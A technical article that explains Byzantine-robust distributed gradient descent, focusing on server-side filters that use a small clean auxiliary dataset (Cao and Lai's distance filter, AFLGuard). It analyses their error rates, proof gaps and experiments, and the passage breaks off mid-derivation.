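# Filtering Byzantine gradients with a small clean auxiliary dataset, and the resulting error rates

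## Distributed training with untrusted workers and a few clean samples

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. A central server holds the model, while the other machines, called workers, hold the training data and compute how the model should change. Engineers split the work this way when the data are too large for one machine, or when the data have to stay where they are, such as on people's phones or in hospitals. The second case is called federated learning. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that an attacker can easily reprogram the data owners' devices and then send the server anything.

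Most defences compare the workers with one another and discount the outliers, which works only while the bad workers are a minority. A smaller family of methods gives the server a small set of clean samples, called the auxiliary dataset. The server computes a gradient from those samples and rejects, or gives less weight to, workers that disagree with it. Such methods can work even when most workers are bad. For most of them, though, the proven error is of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters and $N_A$ the number of clean samples, and the server could achieve that by training on the clean samples alone. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, removed the factor $\sqrt{d}$ under conditions that include a number of workers proportional to $d$.

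### One round of gradient descent

A model with parameter vector $\theta\in\mathbb{R}^d$ has loss $f(X,\theta)$ on one sample $X$, such as an image with its label. The population loss $F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[f(X,\theta)]$ is the average loss over the true data distribution, and training aims to find the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise it. The population gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$ gives the slope of $F$ along each of the $d$ coordinates. It cannot be computed because the true distribution is unknown, so every method below estimates it.

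There are $m$ workers, each with $n$ samples. One round of standard distributed gradient descent goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ to all workers.
2. Worker $j$ computes $g_j$, the gradient of the loss averaged over its own $n$ samples, and sends it back.
3. The server averages what it receives and takes a step of size $\eta$ downhill: $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_j g_j$.

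The proofs need two assumptions about the curvature of $F$. Strong convexity with constant $c$ means that $F$ curves upwards at least as fast as a bowl of curvature $c$:

$$F(\theta')\ge F(\theta)+\langle\nabla F(\theta),\theta'-\theta\rangle+\tfrac{c}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

Smoothness with constant $M$ sets an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes, $\|\nabla F(\theta)-\nabla F(\theta')\|\le M\|\theta-\theta'\|$. With the exact population gradient and a step of $c/(2M^2)$, each round multiplies the distance to $\theta^*$ by at most $\sqrt{1-c^2/(4M^2)}$, so the distance shrinks exponentially. With an estimated gradient, the distance stops shrinking at an error floor, however long training runs. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, bound that floor by $2\Delta/c$ when the gradient estimate is never off by more than $\Delta$. The learning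 problem therefore reduces to estimating one mean vector well in every round.

Neural network losses are not strongly convex. For smooth losses, without assuming convexity, Yin and colleagues prove the weaker result that the population gradient's norm is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta$ at some round.

Zhao and Wan trained a small network on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network has one hidden layer of 32 units, which gives it $784\times32+32\times10$ weights and 42 biases.

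| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | model parameters | 25,450 |
| $m$ | workers | 500 |
| $n$ | samples per worker | about 120 |
| $q$ | bad workers | 350 |
| $\alpha$ | honest fraction of workers | 0.3 |
| $N_A$ | clean samples on the server | 50 |

Suppose also, for illustration, that the gradient on a single sample equals the population gradient plus independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Real gradient noise is uneven and correlated, and the weights attached to border pixels that are always blank have none. Under this assumption, an average over $s$ samples differs from the population gradient by about $\sqrt{d/s}$. One honest worker's gradient is then off by about 14.6, and the gradient from the server's 50 clean samples by about 22.6. If the server knew which 150 workers were honest, it could pool their 18,000 samples and be off by only about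 1.2. A defence that uses the workers could therefore reduce the server's error from 22.6 to about 1.2 at best.

### How one bad worker ruins an average

A Byzantine worker may send any vector, through fault or malice. The name comes from the "Byzantine generals problem" of Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), which is about reaching agreement when some of the parties lie. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the Byzantine workers know all the data on all the machines, the server's program and its random bits. They can collude, and a different set of up to $q$ workers can be Byzantine in each round. Few real attackers have such powers, but the assumption is useful because a defence that works under it also works against crashed machines, faulty memory and less capable attackers.

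Even one such worker can corrupt a plain average. Take five workers and a model with two parameters. Four honest workers send (1.0, 2.1), (0.9, 1.9), (1.1, 2.0) and (1.0, 2.0), whose average is (1, 2). The fifth sends (−9, −18). The average of all five is now (−1, −2), so the server steps in a direction that increases the loss. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, show that a bad worker among $m$ workers can make the average equal any chosen vector $U$ by sending $mU$ minus the sum of everyone else's gradients. The same attack works on any weighted average with nonzero weights fixed in advance.

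With 500 workers, a single attacker who wants to reverse the average gradient has to send a vector 999 times as long as the honest average, which a simple limit on length would catch. If 350 of the workers are attackers, each needs to send only about −1.9 times the honest average, and a vector of that length no longer stands out.

Experimenters rarely build the strongest possible attack. Three stock ones recur in the literature:

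- Sign flip: the worker sends an honest gradient multiplied by a negative number.
- Random vector: the worker sends noise, for instance one normal draw per coordinate, as in the experiments of Zhao and Wan.
- Label flip: the worker computes its gradient correctly but on false labels, for instance with each digit $y$ replaced by $9-y$.

Label flipping produces vectors of ordinary size but can still reduce accuracy. Yin and colleagues tested it by training a logistic regression model on MNIST with 40 workers, 5% of them Byzantine. Accuracy under plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

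### Defences that rely on an honest majority

The usual remedy changes only the last step of the round, replacing the average with a statistic that a minority of workers cannot shift far. Four such rules are common.

Chen and colleagues use the geometric median of means. The server divides the workers into $k$ groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the point whose summed distance to the $k$ averages is smallest. Since $q$ bad workers can corrupt at most $q$ groups, choosing $k$ somewhat above $2q$ leaves a majority of groups clean. If a fraction $b$ of the group averages is bad and the rest lie within $r$ of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within $r\cdot 2(1-b)/(1-2b)$ of it. That factor is 3.5 at $b=0.3$ and 11 at $b=0.45$, and grows without limit as $b$ approaches one half. With $N=mn$ samples in total, they prove an error of order $\max\{\sqrt{dq/N},\sqrt{d/N}\}$.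 The best possible rate with no failures is $\sqrt{d/N}$, so bad workers raise the error rate by a factor of at most $\sqrt{q}$. Chen and colleagues think a finer analysis might remove that factor. The theorem requires more than about $d\log(N/k)$ samples per group. The MNIST network doesn't meet this requirement with a single bad worker, because the smallest workable $k$ is 4, which gives each group about 15,000 samples for 25,450 parameters.

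Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, outputs one of the vectors it receives. For each worker, the server adds up the squared distances to the $m-q-2$ nearest other vectors, then picks the worker with the lowest total. If the sum included all the vectors, one attacker could shift their mean by sending a huge vector, and a second could send a vector at the new mean and be chosen. Krum needs $2q+2<m$, and it guarantees that on average the chosen vector points roughly along the population gradient, provided that gradient is long compared with the noise in one worker's estimate. This condition is hard to meet in high dimensions. With 50 bad workers instead of 350, and the noise assumed above, the gradient of the MNIST network would have to be longer than about 1,190 for the guarantee to apply. The guarantee also fails near the optimum, where the gradient goes to zero. Yin and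 colleagues also note that the analysis gives no error rate for a fixed number of samples.

The coordinate-wise median treats each of the $d$ coordinates separately and takes the ordinary median of the $m$ values. Yin and colleagues prove an error, up to constants and logarithms, of

$$V\left(\frac{q}{m\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{mn}}+\frac1n\right),$$

where $V^2$ bounds the total variance of a single sample's gradient. Since the variance adds up over coordinates, $V$ itself usually grows like $\sqrt d$. The server need not know $q$, but the theorem holds only if $\sqrt{d/m}$, times a logarithmic factor, is below one half. For the MNIST network $\sqrt{d/m}$ is about 7.

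The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest $\beta$ fraction and the smallest $\beta$ fraction of the values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The server needs an upper bound on the share of bad workers, $q/m$, because $\beta$ must be at least that large. The gradients must also have thinner tails than the median requires. When $\beta$ is proportional to $q/m$, the error is of order $d\left(\frac{q}{m\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\right)$, without the $1/n$ term in the median's error.

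On the five vectors of the small example, the geometric median (with each worker as its own group), Krum and the coordinate-wise median return exactly (1.0, 2.0). The trimmed mean returns about (0.97, 1.97). In the label-flip test, the median restored accuracy to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%.

Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve an error below order $\frac{q}{m\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{mn}}$. Their trimmed mean matches this bound in $m$, $n$ and $q$, and so does the median once $n$ is at least of order $m$. They call the rates optimal in this sense, but neither rule matches the bound in $d$. With an honest majority, this gap comes from the rules rather than the problem itself. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, when only a bound on the gradient's covariance is known, coordinate-wise rules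 must have an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in their error, which newer mean estimators avoid.

### Why no such rule survives a bad majority

All of these guarantees require fewer than half the workers to be bad, and *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) still makes this assumption. In practice, training can fail with fewer bad workers. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) describes a sign-flip test on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, in which training broke down before a quarter of the workers were bad. Honest workers with such different data send very different gradients, which makes bad gradients harder to detect.

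No rule for combining the workers' messages can guarantee an accurate model if half the workers may be Byzantine. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this using a model with one parameter. Half the workers hold data for which the right answer is −1, the other half hold data for which it is +1, and either half could be the honest one. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so to guarantee accuracy to within 1/2, its one output would have to be within 1/2 of both −1 and +1, which is impossible.

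Zhao and Wan observe that when the honest share $\alpha$ is smaller still, the attacker can produce on the order of $1/\alpha$ clusters of gradients, only one of them honest. In the running example, 150 workers are honest. Suppose 150 of the attackers compute gradients on images labelled $9-y$, and another 150 use the label $y+1$, with 9 becoming 0. The remaining 50 attackers can send anything. The server now receives three clusters of 150 vectors. Each is internally consistent, and each is what honest workers would send under some naming of the digits, so the server cannot determine from the 500 vectors alone which cluster is honest.

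### The auxiliary dataset and the comparison it invites

Fifty correctly labelled images can. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, made this idea precise in what they call the semi-verified model: a learner sees many data points, of which only a fraction $\alpha$ are real, plus a few verified points that certainly come from the true distribution. The verified points break the symmetry that defeats every rule based on the untrusted data alone. (Without them, the most a learner can do is output a short list of candidate answers, one of which is close to the truth.)

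In distributed training the verified points are the auxiliary dataset, and the server holds them itself. Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, have the server pick a small clean set $S_0$ at random before training and keep it throughout. In every round the server computes the baseline gradient,

$$\bar g_0(\theta)=\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i\in S_0}\nabla f(X_i,\theta),$$

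and uses it to judge what the workers send. The baseline is honest but noisy. In the running example its error of 22.6 is larger than that of any single honest worker, because the server has 50 samples and each worker has about 120.

Once the server has clean data, it can also train on that data alone, following the baseline gradient and ignoring the workers' messages. No number of Byzantine workers can harm this auxiliary-only training, but it makes no use of the honest ones. Zhao and Wan include it in their experiments as "Master only", the baseline for judging whether the workers' gradients add anything. Because auxiliary-only training also converges, a proof that a method converges despite 350 Byzantine workers out of 500 is weak evidence for the method. To show that the workers' gradients help, the method's error bound must be smaller than the auxiliary-only bound. Cao and Lai acknowledge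 that theirs is not smaller when the number of attackers is unknown, because the proof must then cover the case in which every worker is Byzantine and the server can trust only the clean samples.

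## Accepting only gradients close to the server's own

Cao and Lai proposed discarding any worker's gradient that lies too far from the server's own baseline gradient. They presented the method at a signal-processing conference in 2018, in *Robust Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, and published the full version in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in November 2019.

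### The algorithm and its capped version

Each round starts as in ordinary distributed gradient descent, with every worker $j$ sending the server a vector $g_j$. The server also computes the baseline gradient $\bar g_0$ and then proceeds as follows:

1. The server accepts $g_j$ if $\|g_j-\bar g_0\|\le\xi\,\|\bar g_0\|$, where $\xi$ is a positive number chosen in advance.
2. The server averages the accepted vectors and the baseline, weighting each by the number of samples behind it. If $V$ is the set of accepted workers, the result is

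$$G=\frac{N_A\,\bar g_0+n\sum_{j\in V}g_j}{N_A+n|V|}.$$

3. The server takes the step $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,G$.

The 2018 version weights every accepted vector and the baseline equally. The journal version weights them by sample count and requires the auxiliary dataset to be no larger than the smallest worker's dataset.

The server accepts a gradient only if it lies in a ball of radius $\xi\|\bar g_0\|$ around the baseline gradient $\bar g_0$. If $\xi$ is below 1, every vector in the ball is between $1-\xi$ and $1+\xi$ times as long as the baseline and makes an angle of at most $\arcsin\xi$ with it. An average of points in a ball is also in the ball, so $G$ lies within $\xi\|\bar g_0\|$ of the baseline, which is why the method tolerates any number of Byzantine workers.

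A variant uses an upper bound $p$ on the number of Byzantine workers, and $p$ may exceed half of all workers. The server applies the same test, sorts the accepted vectors by their distance from the baseline, and averages only the closest $m-p$ of them with the baseline.

### One round worked by hand

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a population gradient of (4, 3), which the server does not know. The server's 10 clean samples give a baseline gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5. Each of the four workers has 20 samples. With $\xi=0.4$, the server accepts vectors within 2 of the baseline.

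| Worker | Vector sent | Distance from baseline | Server's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (3.8, 3.2) | 1.13 | accept |
| B, honest | (4.6, 2.6) | 2.13 | reject |
| C, Byzantine | (−4, −3) | 9.90 | reject |
| D, Byzantine | (1.8, 5.4) | 1.84 | accept |

Worker C sends the population gradient with its sign flipped, and the server easily rejects it. Worker D knows or guesses the baseline and sends a vector inside the ball, on the side away from the population gradient. The server's average is (2.84, 4.24), which is 1.70 from the population gradient. The baseline alone was 1.41 away, so the server would have done better to ignore all four workers. If D had sent the same flipped gradient as C, the server would have rejected that too, and the average would have been (3.53, 3.47), which is 0.66 away.

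Raising $\xi$ to 0.5 makes the server accept honest worker B as well, which lowers the error to 1.01. The capped version does worse. With $p=2$, the true number of attackers, the server keeps only the two accepted vectors closest to the baseline, A and D. This drops an honest worker and keeps an attacker, so the error rises back to 1.70.

The example also shows a gap in the proof for the capped version. Cao and Lai assume that once all honest workers pass the test, any Byzantine vector that survives the sort is no farther from the population gradient than the worst honest vector. But sorting guarantees this only for distance from the baseline. With $\xi=0.5$, both honest workers pass, yet D's vector is 3.26 from the population gradient while B's is 0.72 away. By the triangle inequality, a correct bound needs an extra term of up to twice the baseline's error, which is the error the workers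 were supposed to reduce.

### Choosing the acceptance radius

A small $\xi$ limits what an attacker can do inside the ball, but it also shuts out more honest workers. Cao and Lai set

$$\xi=c'\,N_A^{-1/4}$$

for a constant $c'$. At any point where the population gradient is not zero, an honest worker's gradient and the baseline each miss it by an amount that shrinks roughly like $N_A^{-1/2}$, since the worker has at least as many samples as the server. The acceptance radius shrinks more slowly, like $N_A^{-1/4}$. With enough clean samples the radius therefore exceeds the disagreement between honest machines, while still going to zero and leaving attackers less and less room.

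Their acceptance lemma guarantees that, if $N_A$ is large enough, an honest worker passes the test at every $\theta$ with probability at least $(1-\delta)^2-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number that the analyst picks.

The words "at every $\theta$" are a problem, because the acceptance radius shrinks along with the baseline gradient as training approaches the best parameters. Write $r=\|\theta-\theta^*\|$ for the distance still to go. The proof requires

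$$\xi\ge\frac{48\,\Delta_2}{c}+\frac{24\,\Delta_1}{c\,r},$$

where $c$ is the strong convexity constant. The quantity $\Delta_1$ bounds the baseline's noise at the optimum and $\Delta_2$ bounds how fast that noise grows with distance from it. Both are of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$, apart from logarithms. Cao and Lai satisfy the inequality by setting $c'$ to whatever value makes the two sides equal. That value contains $1/r$, so it isn't a constant, and it grows without limit as $r$ goes to zero, even though the same proof assumes $\xi\le1$. With a true constant $c'$, the argument works only while $r$ is at least of order $\sqrt d\,N_A^{-1/4}$. This distance is larger than the $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ error of auxiliary-only training by a factor of $N_A^{1/4}$.

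The failure is real, not a result of loose constants. Near the optimum, the population gradient is close to zero, so the baseline is almost pure noise. Under the running example's noise assumption, the baseline's length is then about $\sqrt{d/N_A}$. An honest worker's gradient differs from the baseline by about $\sqrt{d/n+d/N_A}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+N_A/n}$. This factor is always above 1, so in a model with many parameters, a server with $\xi<1$ will reject nearly every honest gradient near the end of training.

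For the MNIST network with 50 clean images and about 120 images per worker, an honest worker's gradient near the optimum differs from the server's by about 26.9, and the server's gradient has length about 22.6. The server would therefore need $\xi\ge1.19$ to accept honest workers there. Cao and Lai used $c'=1.5$ in their main regression test, which gives $\xi=0.56$ for 50 clean images. With that value, the server accepts honest workers only while the population gradient is longer than about 42. Below that length, it rejects them and trains on its 50 images alone.

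The convergence theorem, by contrast, requires a small $\xi$. In the proof, an accepted vector can be off by up to $\xi$ times the gradient's length, which can be as large as $Mr$. This error must be smaller than the progress that strong convexity guarantees, so $\xi$ must be below about $c/(2M)$. In the regression test, the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, so the limit is 0.005, but Cao and Lai used $\xi=0.2667$. To reach 0.005 with $c'=1.5$, the server would need about 8 billion clean samples. A filter that tight would also exclude honest workers for most of training. If a worker and the server have the same number of samples, an honest gradient passes only while the population gradient is at least about 280 times as long as the baseline's error.

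### Whether the server redraws its clean samples

In the text of the journal paper, Cao and Lai describe a fixed auxiliary dataset. But the pseudocode for both versions places the random choice inside the training loop, so the server draws a new set every round. The 2018 pseudocode places the choice before the loop. The algorithm's end point differs depending on whether the set is fixed or redrawn each round.

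Suppose the set is fixed and $\xi<1$. Every vector in the ball then points less than 90 degrees away from the baseline, and the server's average satisfies

$$\langle G,\bar g_0\rangle\ge(1-\xi)\,\|\bar g_0\|^2 .$$

Each sufficiently small step therefore lowers the loss on the auxiliary dataset, whatever the workers send. If that loss is smooth and strongly convex, training converges to its minimum, the same point that training on the auxiliary dataset alone would reach. The baseline gradient and the acceptance radius are both zero there. Workers, whether honest or Byzantine, can affect the path and speed of training but not where it converges. Honest gradients can still produce a better model if the server stops training before it converges.

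This problem is worse with a neural network. A network with 25,450 parameters can fit 50 images almost perfectly, and the baseline gradient then falls almost to zero. After that, the server stops accepting honest gradients, even if training on the 18,000 images held by honest workers could still improve the network a lot.

Redrawing the auxiliary set every round removes this fixed end point, because the baseline then has fresh noise each time and its errors partly cancel. But the server needs a pool of clean data much larger than $N_A$. Cao and Lai's regression problem has 100,000 training samples. If the server drew 1,000 of them at random in each of 140 rounds, it would use about three quarters of them at least once. A fair comparison would give auxiliary-only training the same pool, and with that much clean data it would need little help from workers. A fixed set is the realistic case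 when people have to check the clean samples by hand.

### What the experiments found

Cao and Lai first tested the filter on simulated linear regression with $d=20$. They split 100,000 samples evenly among 100 workers, gave the server 1,000 clean samples and set $\xi=0.2667$. The Byzantine workers either flipped the sign of their gradients or sent random vectors. With 48 attackers, the filter, auxiliary-only training, and Chen and colleagues' geometric median of means all converged. With 90 attackers, the median of means failed, but the filter still reached a lower loss than auxiliary-only training.

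With 60 sign-flip attackers, auxiliary-only training took 300 rounds to bring the loss down to 1.9, the basic filter took 140, and the capped version, with $p=75$, took 174. Comparing vectors makes each round slower, so total running time fell by 47% for the basic filter and by only 6% for the capped one. The capped version was slower because it keeps at most $100-75=25$ workers, although 40 were honest. Filtering can speed up training in this way even if the final model is no better than one trained on the clean samples alone. The clean dataset was also large for the model, with 50 samples per parameter, whereas the MNIST network has about 500 parameters per clean image.

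The capped version did better than the basic one against 60 workers sending random vectors. Cao and Lai attribute this to some random vectors passing the basic test. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the geometry, because at $\xi=0.2667$ an accepted vector must lie within 15.5 degrees of the baseline. In 20 dimensions, a vector with a uniformly random direction falls within that angle about once in a trillion draws. Either the random attack favoured certain directions or something else caused the difference.

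For the tests on real images they trained logistic regression on two pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and cars and planes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The MNIST task had 12,000 training images and the CIFAR-10 task 10,000. They used 50 workers and 200 clean images for each task, and compared the basic filter with four alternatives under both kinds of attack:

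| Method | 20 attackers of 50 | 30 attackers of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | works | fails |
| Median of means | works, but slowly under sign flips | fails |
| Auxiliary-only training | works | works |
| Zeno, keeping 5 gradients | works | beats auxiliary-only training |
| Distance filter | best accuracy | best accuracy |

Zeno, which ranks gradients by how much they would lower the loss on clean data, did worse than the distance filter partly because Cao and Lai had it keep only five gradients when at least 20 workers were honest. When they let it keep 20, its accuracy was similar to the distance filter's. Both methods thus appear to have benefited from the honest workers, but the distance filter did so without an estimate of how many there were.

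All of these attacks are easy to detect. A gradient with its sign flipped is about twice the baseline's length away from the baseline, so any $\xi$ below 1 rejects it. None of the attackers in these tests chose a harmful vector inside the ball, as worker D did in the hand-worked round.

The 2018 test left much more room for such an attacker. Cao and Lai used 50 clean samples, 100 workers with 100 samples each, and $\xi=0.975$. At that setting, an attacker can pass by sending the baseline scaled down to 2.5% of its length. If 90 attackers did so, and all ten honest workers passed with vectors about as long as the baseline, the average step would be 13% of its normal length. Training would still move in the right direction, but far more slowly.

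### AFLGuard and asynchronous training

The methods described so far require the server to wait for every worker in each round. In asynchronous training, the server updates the model as soon as any one worker's gradient arrives, so slow devices do not hold up fast ones. The server then cannot use Krum or a median, because it has only one gradient at a time. An honest gradient may also be out of date, since the model can change several times while the worker is computing it.

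A baseline gradient still works as a reference in this setting. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, applied the same relative-distance rule to one gradient at a time. When worker $j$'s gradient arrives, the server compares it with a baseline that it recomputes every ten updates. It accepts the gradient if

$$\|g_j-\bar g_0\|\le\lambda\,\|\bar g_0\|,$$

where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\xi$, and applies it directly to the model. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged.

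Unlike Cao and Lai's server, this one never takes a step along its own baseline gradient, so if every worker is Byzantine and sends vectors that fail the test, the model never leaves its starting point. Fang and colleagues state that their error bound shrinks with the number of iterations for any number of malicious workers, but this can be true only if the iteration count leaves out rejected gradients.

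The AFLGuard experiments used up to 100 workers, 20% of them malicious by default, and a clean dataset of 100 samples. For the real-world datasets, half of the clean samples came from a single class, to imitate a server whose data do not match the workers'. On MNIST, plain asynchronous training misclassified 5% of test images without an attack and about 90% under four of the five attacks. AFLGuard's error was 6% without an attack and 7% under each of the five attacks. Training on the 100 clean samples alone gave an error of 21%, so the workers' data helped.

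The comparison with auxiliary-only training is uneven. Fang and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on another 200 clean images, spread evenly over the ten digits, so AFLGuard relied on 300 in total. The 21% figure comes from a model trained on 100 clean images, half of them showing the same digit.

Tuning gave $\lambda=1.5$ for MNIST and 1.8 for CIFAR-10. Values this large make sense for honest workers because, by the noise calculation above, 100 clean samples and batches of 32 give a typical difference near the optimum of about twice the baseline's length. But the theorem holds only if $\lambda$ is below $c/M$, which is never more than 1. Fang and colleagues also used $\lambda=1.5$ on a regression problem designed to satisfy the theorem's other assumptions on the loss.

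A ball with $\lambda>1$ contains vectors that point in the opposite direction to the baseline. An attacker can send the reversed baseline at half its length when $\lambda=1.5$, and at 80% when $\lambda=1.8$. If honest gradients equal the baseline on average and always pass, attackers can turn the average step uphill once they supply more than two thirds of the gradients at $\lambda=1.5$, or more than 56% at $\lambda=1.8$. With these settings AFLGuard no longer tolerates an arbitrary number of attackers. The experiments used at most 45% attackers, and the sign-flip attack multiplied gradients by −10, which puts them far outside either ball.

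### Later versions of the rule

AFLGuard did less well when Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested it in *SecureAFL*, which shares an author, Minghong Fang, with the original paper. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 50 workers and 100 clean samples, AFLGuard's error without an attack was 22%, against 12% for plain asynchronous training. Fang and colleagues had reported 17% and 15%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, AFLGuard's error rose from 43% without an attack to 92% under Min-Max, an attack that pushes its gradients as far as it can while staying within the spread of the honest ones. Gao and colleagues also found that AFLGuard did worse as workers' gradients became more out of date, and as workers' data differed more from one another's and so from the server's clean samples.

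Their own method needs no clean data. The server predicts the gradients of absent workers from their past behaviour and takes the coordinate-wise median of these predictions and the newly arrived gradient, provided the new gradient has not changed too abruptly since the same worker's last one. In their tests it had lower error than AFLGuard in nearly every case, but its convergence proof requires an honest majority, so the method gives up the main advantage of an auxiliary dataset. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) also avoids clean data, by clustering the workers' updates, but Gao and colleagues point out that its server must wait for a batch of updates before acting. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, argue more generally that differences in data and devices undermine defences based on model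 similarity.

When there is no server, each worker can use its own model as the reference. Jin, He and Dai (2019), in *Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data*, had every worker fetch the others' parameters, average its own with the $m-p-1$ closest, and then take a gradient step on its own data. They claim that this tolerates any number of attackers, but their proof assumes that an accepted Byzantine model is the worker's own model plus random noise with no preferred direction, which excludes an attacker who consistently pushes the model in one direction. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) also has each worker check its neighbours' models by their distance from its own. The check takes little computation, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of neighbours.

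Designers still use the baseline's length to set the acceptance threshold. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, replaces the ball with separate limits on length and direction. It accepts an update $u$ only if $\|u\|\le\kappa\|\bar g_0\|$ and the cosine of the angle between $u$ and the baseline is at least a threshold $\tau$. Two servers run both tests on secret shares of each update, so neither has to see the update. Unlike a ball with $\xi<1$, these limits set no minimum length. In the form of the tests the servers compute, even an all-zero vector passes, and enough such vectors would slow training under a plain average.

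## Why the error is of order sqrt(d/N_A)

Zhao and Wan give the error rate $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ for the distance filter and the other early methods that use an auxiliary dataset. For the distance filter, the derivation first bounds the noise in the baseline gradient at one fixed set of parameters, then extends the bound to all parameters at once. It then adds the most that accepted workers can shift the average, and converts the gradient error into an error in the model.

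### Noise in the baseline gradient

Take a parameter vector $\theta$ that does not depend on the clean samples, and write $e_i=\nabla f(X_i,\theta)-\nabla F(\theta)$ for the noise in the gradient of clean sample $i$. The baseline's mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar g_0-\nabla F\|^2=\frac{1}{N_A^2}\sum_{i,k}\mathbb{E}\langle e_i,e_k\rangle=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N_A}.$$

The terms with $i\ne k$ vanish because the samples are independent and the noise has mean zero. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a single sample's gradient, and its trace is the sum of the variances of the $d$ coordinates. If no coordinate has variance above $\sigma^2$, the trace is at most $\sigma^2d$ and the typical error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{d/N_A}$. For 25,450 parameters, 50 clean images and $\sigma=1$, this bound is 22.6, the value in the running example.

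In a large model the actual error rarely strays far from this value. If the noise is Gaussian, the error exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N_A}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_{\max}\log(1/\delta)}{N_A}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance in the noisiest direction. In the running example, the error therefore stays below 23.0 with 99% probability.

### A bound that holds at every point

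During training, the parameters depend on the clean samples because the server used those samples in earlier rounds. Byzantine workers can also steer the model towards points where the baseline is unusually inaccurate. Chen and colleagues deal with this dependence by proving a bound that holds for every $\theta$ at once, and Cao and Lai reuse their argument for the baseline gradient.

The argument begins at the optimum $\theta^*$. The length of an error vector $e$ is its largest inner product with any unit vector. We can choose at most $6^d$ unit vectors so that every unit vector lies within 1/2 of one of them. If $v$ is the unit vector along $e$ and $v_j$ is the nearest chosen vector, then $\langle e,v_j\rangle\ge\|e\|/2$. The length of $e$ is therefore at most twice its largest inner product with a chosen vector.

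Cao and Lai assume that the noise in any one direction has tails no heavier than exponential, with scale $\sigma_1$. The average over $N_A$ samples then exceeds $\Delta_1$ in a given direction with probability at most $\exp(-N_A\Delta_1^2/2\sigma_1^2)$. Adding this up over $6^d$ directions gives

$$\exp\!\left(d\log6-\frac{N_A\Delta_1^2}{2\sigma_1^2}\right).$$

Setting the total equal to $\delta/3$ and solving for $\Delta_1$ gives

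$$\Delta_1=\sqrt2\,\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log6+\log(3/\delta)}{N_A}},$$

and the baseline's error at $\theta^*$ is below $2\Delta_1$ with probability at least $1-\delta/3$. The $d$ under the root comes from the number of directions, which is exponential in $d$.

Away from the optimum, the noise can grow with the distance $r=\|\theta-\theta^*\|$. The proof assumes that the change in a sample's gradient noise between $\theta^*$ and $\theta$, divided by $r$, also has exponential tails, with scale $\sigma_2$. It lays a fine grid over the parameter set, repeats the argument at each grid point, and uses the smoothness of the loss to cover the gaps. The number of grid points is again exponential in $d$, so the grid adds only another multiple of $d$, with logarithms, under the root. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\theta$ then satisfies

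$$\|\bar g_0(\theta)-\nabla F(\theta)\|\le 8\Delta_2\,r+4\Delta_1 .$$

Leaving out terms that grow only logarithmically, the second constant is

$$\Delta_2\approx\sqrt2\,\sigma_2\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_A}\left(\log18+\log\frac{M_+}{\sigma_2}+\frac12\log\frac{N_A}{d}\right)},$$

where $M_+$ is the larger of $M$ and a smoothness constant for the sample gradients.

The exponential tail bound applies only to moderate deviations, so $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ must both be small enough. Chen and colleagues list both conditions in their proposition. Cao and Lai use them in their proof but omit them from their proposition.

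Covering all directions loosens the bound by a constant factor. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, $2\Delta_1$ is about $3.8\sqrt{d/N_A}$. In the running example, this is 85, while the real error is about 22.6. The final bound contains $4\Delta_1$, which is about 170.

Gradients with heavier tails would break the assumption, but the server could keep the same rate in $N_A$ by replacing its plain average with a trimmed mean. For one-dimensional data with finite variance $\sigma^2$, *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) gives a trimmed mean of $2n$ samples whose error is at most $9\sigma\sqrt{\log(8/\delta)/n}$ with probability $1-\delta$.

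### From the baseline to the filtered average

The server's average $G$ mixes the baseline with the vectors it accepts. Let $w_j$ be the weight of accepted worker $j$. Since all the weights, including the baseline's own, add up to 1,

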